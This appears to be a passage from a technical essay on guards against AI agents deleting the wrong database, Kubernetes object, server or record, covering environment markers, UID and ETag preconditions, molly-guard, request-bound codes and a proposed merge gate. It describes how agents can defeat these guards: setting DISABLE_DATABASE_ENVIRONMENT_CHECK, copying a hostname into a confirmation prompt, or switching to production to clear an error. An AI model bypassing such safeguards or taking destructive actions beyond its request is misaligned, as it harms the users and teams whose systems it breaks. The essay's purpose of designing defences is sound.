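Copying a database also copies its marker. Hashrocket's *Rails 5 saves environment in the DB* warns that restoring a staging or production database into development can cause a mismatch error, which a developer can fix with `rails db:environment:set`. That error is a false alarm, but a missed mismatch is worse. If a team builds a new production database from a copy of staging and forgets to reset the marker, an agent running Rails in staging mode can drop production without an error.

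The refusal message names the environment. According to rdoc.info's *Exception*, it refers to "a destructive action against your 'production' database". In Cuadron and Gupta's coding study, agents made better use of a specific fact than of a bare rejection. But the message also tells anyone who is sure how to continue, which is to turn the check off by setting the environment variable `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK`. An agent that firmly believes it is on staging may do this.

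Some developers don't want the check. *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases* reports complaints that the extra table clutters the database. The Ruby Toolbox's *Stub Protected Environments* lists an add-on that disables the check. The add-on's developers call the check "extremely obtrusive" and give the example of a missing-marker error that tells users to run a command setting the marker to `development`. An agent that ran that command on an unmarked production database would remove the protection the marker was meant to provide.

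### Deleting by name and deleting by unique ID

Kubernetes, the system that `kubectl` controls, can tie a deletion to one particular object. Every object has a name and a unique ID (UID). Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs* explains that a new object can reuse a deleted object's name, but every new object gets its own UID.

At 10:00, a user asks an agent to delete `report-builder`, a program that has been crashing since Friday. The agent finds it and reads its UID, which ends in 41c7. At 10:05, a colleague deletes the faulty program and installs a repaired version under the same name, with a UID ending in 9e20. At 10:10, the agent runs:

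`kubectl delete deployment report-builder`

Kubernetes deletes the repaired version. The agent then looks for `report-builder`, finds nothing, and correctly reports that the faulty program is gone. But the colleague had already removed that program, and the agent deleted its replacement.

The agent's harness could have sent a conditional request through the Kubernetes API instead. Kubernetes' *DeleteOptions* lists the UID as a possible precondition, which the harness would include like this, with the UID shortened:

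`"preconditions": {"uid": "...41c7"}`

The server would compare 41c7 with 9e20, return the error code 409 Conflict, and leave the repaired program running. The error message in the source code of Kubernetes (2014) includes the explanation "The object might have been deleted and then recreated". The server compares the values early, to avoid needless work, and again when it carries out the deletion, so it also catches a replacement made at the last moment. The guard inside the database transaction had the same advantage in the experiment on late changes.

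The condition can also stop the agent from deleting an object with the same name in another environment. If the agent recorded the UID of `report-builder` on staging but sends the deletion to production, the UIDs differ and production rejects the request.

Whether the UID check catches a wrong target depends on where the agent got the UID. The server deletes the target only if its UID matches the one in the request. If the request contains the intended object's UID, the server will delete only that object. But if the agent read the UID from the target, the UIDs match even when the target is the wrong object.

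An agent that has forgotten to switch back from production might look up `report-builder` there and read a UID ending in 77b3. It then requests a deletion on the condition that the UID ends in 77b3. The UID matches, so the server deletes the production program. The precondition confirms only that the agent is deleting the object it looked up. It can confirm that this is the right object only if the UID comes from a separate step that identifies the object the user meant, such as the search of the server inventory in the seven-step procedure.

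A UID also identifies a Kubernetes record, which may outlive the thing it describes. If a team replaces a physical server but keeps its name and Kubernetes record, the UID still matches, and Kubernetes treats the new machine as the old one.

### Conditions on an object's version

An object keeps its UID when someone edits it, so Kubernetes also accepts a condition on the object's version. Suppose the agent reads `report-builder`, and a colleague then adds the note "finance needs this until Friday". The UID still matches but the version doesn't, so a deletion conditional on the version fails and the agent has to read the object again. However, routine updates also change the version, which can cause needless refusals.

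Web services can do the same with the HTTP header `If-Match`. When a program fetches a record, the server may send an ETag, a short label for the record's current version. The program can return that label with its change:

`DELETE /invoices/1042`

`If-Match: "7"`

When a program reads an invoice over HTTP, the server can send a label for the current version, called an ETag, which the program can send back in an If-Match header when it asks to delete the invoice. If the invoice has changed since the program read it, the server refuses the request with 412 Precondition Failed. This check doesn't catch an agent that fetched invoice 1042 when the user meant 1024, because the label matches invoice 1042 and the server deletes it.

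Copying the ETag from invoice 1024 wouldn't necessarily prevent this. An ETag only has to distinguish versions of one record, so a server that counts edits could give both invoices the ETag "7". A Kubernetes UID doesn't have this weakness. `If-Match: *` is weaker than matching a specific ETag, because it requires only that some record exists at the address.

### Typing a name to confirm

In *Molly-Guard* (2025), a network engineer recalls powering off his main Ubuntu server when he meant to shut down a virtual machine. He then installed molly-guard, which intercepts shutdown and restart commands and asks for the machine's name. If someone types `test-vm` because he thinks he is on that machine, molly-guard blocks the command because the name doesn't match.

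Molly-guard was designed for people who work on remote machines over SSH. It checks for signs of an SSH session before prompting, though an administrator can make it prompt every time, according to Debian's *MOLLY-GUARD(8)*. An agent may never see the prompt, because many harnesses run commands non-interactively, and Launchpad's *Binary package “molly-guard” in ubuntu trusty* notes that such commands pass straight through. Launchpad's *Binary package “molly-guard” in ubuntu lunar* adds that anyone can bypass the prompt by running the original programs directly.

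Even an agent that gets the question can answer it without reconsidering anything. It can run `hostname`, copy the result and shut down the wrong server. The same applies to websites such as GitHub that ask users to type a repository's name before deleting it. If the agent has opened `checkout` instead of `checkout-old`, `checkout` appears in both its context and the page, so it can satisfy the prompt by copying that name.

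A person can also copy the name, but typing it draws attention to it. This may partly explain why re-entry worked better than a single click in Adelman and colleagues' hospital trial. An agent would benefit only if the question made it go back to the user's request.

A better confirmation would require something the agent can't find on the target. Suppose a developer requests a deletion through a form and picks `shop-staging-db` from a list. The form creates a code, K7Q2, registers it for that server and adds it to the request. Each server's deletion tool requires a code registered for that server. If the agent has connected to production, K7Q2 won't work, and the agent can't find a valid code by reading production's tables.

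Other details from the request would be easier to use but less reliable. If the tool asked for the repository's owner or the date of its last release, the agent could read both from the wrong repository. K7Q2 works because the developer, not the agent, linked it to an object. It is similar to a credential for a single server and has the same weakness, because if the developer picks the wrong row, the code authorises deletion on the wrong server. When a request arrives as an ordinary sentence, someone still has to work out which server it refers to before the form can issue a code.

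### Are environment labels worth having?

An easier option is to tell the agent which environment it is connected to, with a line in the prompt such as "You are connected to staging" or a tool name such as `query_production`. Similarly, CodegeassBala wanted Terraform to show the account number alongside each planned change, even with a list of allowed accounts in place.

Labels can prevent the mistake, whereas a guard can only block it. An agent that sees "production" next to a volume's identifier may look for a different volume. Labels can also help where a guard would get in the way, such as when an agent is allowed to use both environments and has to choose between them. The line about the public internet that made Mythos 5 drop its original plan in Anthropic's replays was one such label.

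Labels can be false, and agents can ignore them. The statement in Anthropic's prompts that there was no internet access was in effect a false label. A staging label can also become false if the agent runs `kubectl config use-context production` after the harness has written the prompt. The agent would then be better off with no label, because the false one gives it more reason to dismiss signs that it is in production.

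A label typed into a tool description reflects what its writer believed at the time. The harness could instead use the live connection to look up which environment it is connected to before each destructive command. In Terraform, the `aws_caller_identity` data source returns the current account number, and the reply to CodegeassBala shows how to print it in the plan. The harness should translate that number into "production", since 222222222222 means little on its own, and put the label right next to the command so that its effect doesn't fade, as the effect of Anthropic's reminders about scope did.

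A label like this is worth adding, but it can't replace a guard for deletions. The same reply includes code for both. One piece prints the account number and lets Terraform continue, while the other tests the number and produces an error if it is wrong. Every resource has to depend on that test, or Terraform may start planning changes before it has checked the account.

### Withholding a change until the identity is established

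The guards so far start from a known account, host or object. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) instead proposes a rule for entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same company, person or thing. An agent that wrongly merges two companies' records may corrupt everything that later relies on the merged record.

Beránek is concerned with a problem close to false confirmation. An agent that suspects two companies are the same searches for evidence of a connection, finds some, and becomes more confident, although its own suspicion determined what it searched for. His rule lets the agent use such evidence to think and plan, but not to change the shared records. It works as follows:

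1. Search results first go into quarantine. If they raise no apparent conflict, the agent can use them, marked as unverified.
2. When the agent proposes a merge, a separate supervisor works out from the company's policy which claims have to be true. The agent can't substitute easier ones.
3. A separate process decides whether each piece of evidence supports one of those claims. The agent's confidence doesn't count, and neither does the number of documents that agree.
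4. The supervisor allows the merge only if every claim has support and no serious conflict remains. If the evidence is insufficient, it postpones the merge.
5. It checks again, at the moment of the change, that the records, evidence and policy are still the versions it examined.

In his example, Acme Cloud is a brand of the company Acme Global, while Acme AI, Inc. is an unrelated startup. An agent finds three items that seem to link the brand with the startup, but their recorded origins all trace back to the same promotional announcement. The supervisor treats the claim as unproven and postpones the merge. If legal records showed that one company had simply changed its name, the supervisor could approve merging its two records.

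In another example, a company retires the supplier key SUP-041 and later assigns it to a different supplier. A rule that merges records with equal keys would wrongly combine the two suppliers. Beránek's version of the rule accepts the key only for the period when it belonged to the supplier in question.

He has neither built nor tested the design. He plans to measure both false merges and the share of cases resolved correctly. He also plans to compare the design with a similar gate that uses conventional rules, to see whether his way of organising the rules adds anything.

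The design's guarantee, too, holds only if every change passes through the supervisor, the policy requires the right claims, and the process that accepts evidence judges it correctly. If the records don't show that three documents share an origin, the supervisor may not detect it. Beránek also warns that a company's official identifier doesn't prove that a particular mention refers to that company. An agent can make the same mistake with a Kubernetes UID, which is genuine even when it belongs to the wrong program.

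### What guards cannot do

Guards work best at boundaries that someone drew in advance, such as the one between staging and production. Inside a boundary, they often have nothing to check the target against. If an agent may edit all of a company's invoices, its credentials let it change either invoice 1024 or invoice 1042. Checks on the account number, environment marker, and version would also pass for both. Only the user's request can show which invoice the agent should change.

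A guard can also be set to the wrong target. Suppose someone setting up the staging configuration pastes production's account number into `allowed_account_ids`. An agent that correctly logs in to staging gets an error, while one that logs in to production doesn't. The first agent may then switch to production to clear the error. An agent acting correctly could also switch to production if its `staging` token actually belonged to production.

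A team can check for such mistakes by testing each guard with an action it should refuse and one it should allow. Kubernetes has a dry-run option that processes a request without saving any changes. The team can send one dry-run deletion with the wrong UID, which should be refused, and another with the right UID, which should pass. For an account list, someone can try to plan a harmless change from each login. The tester should get the account numbers from the accounts themselves, because copying them from the configuration would repeat the pasted error.
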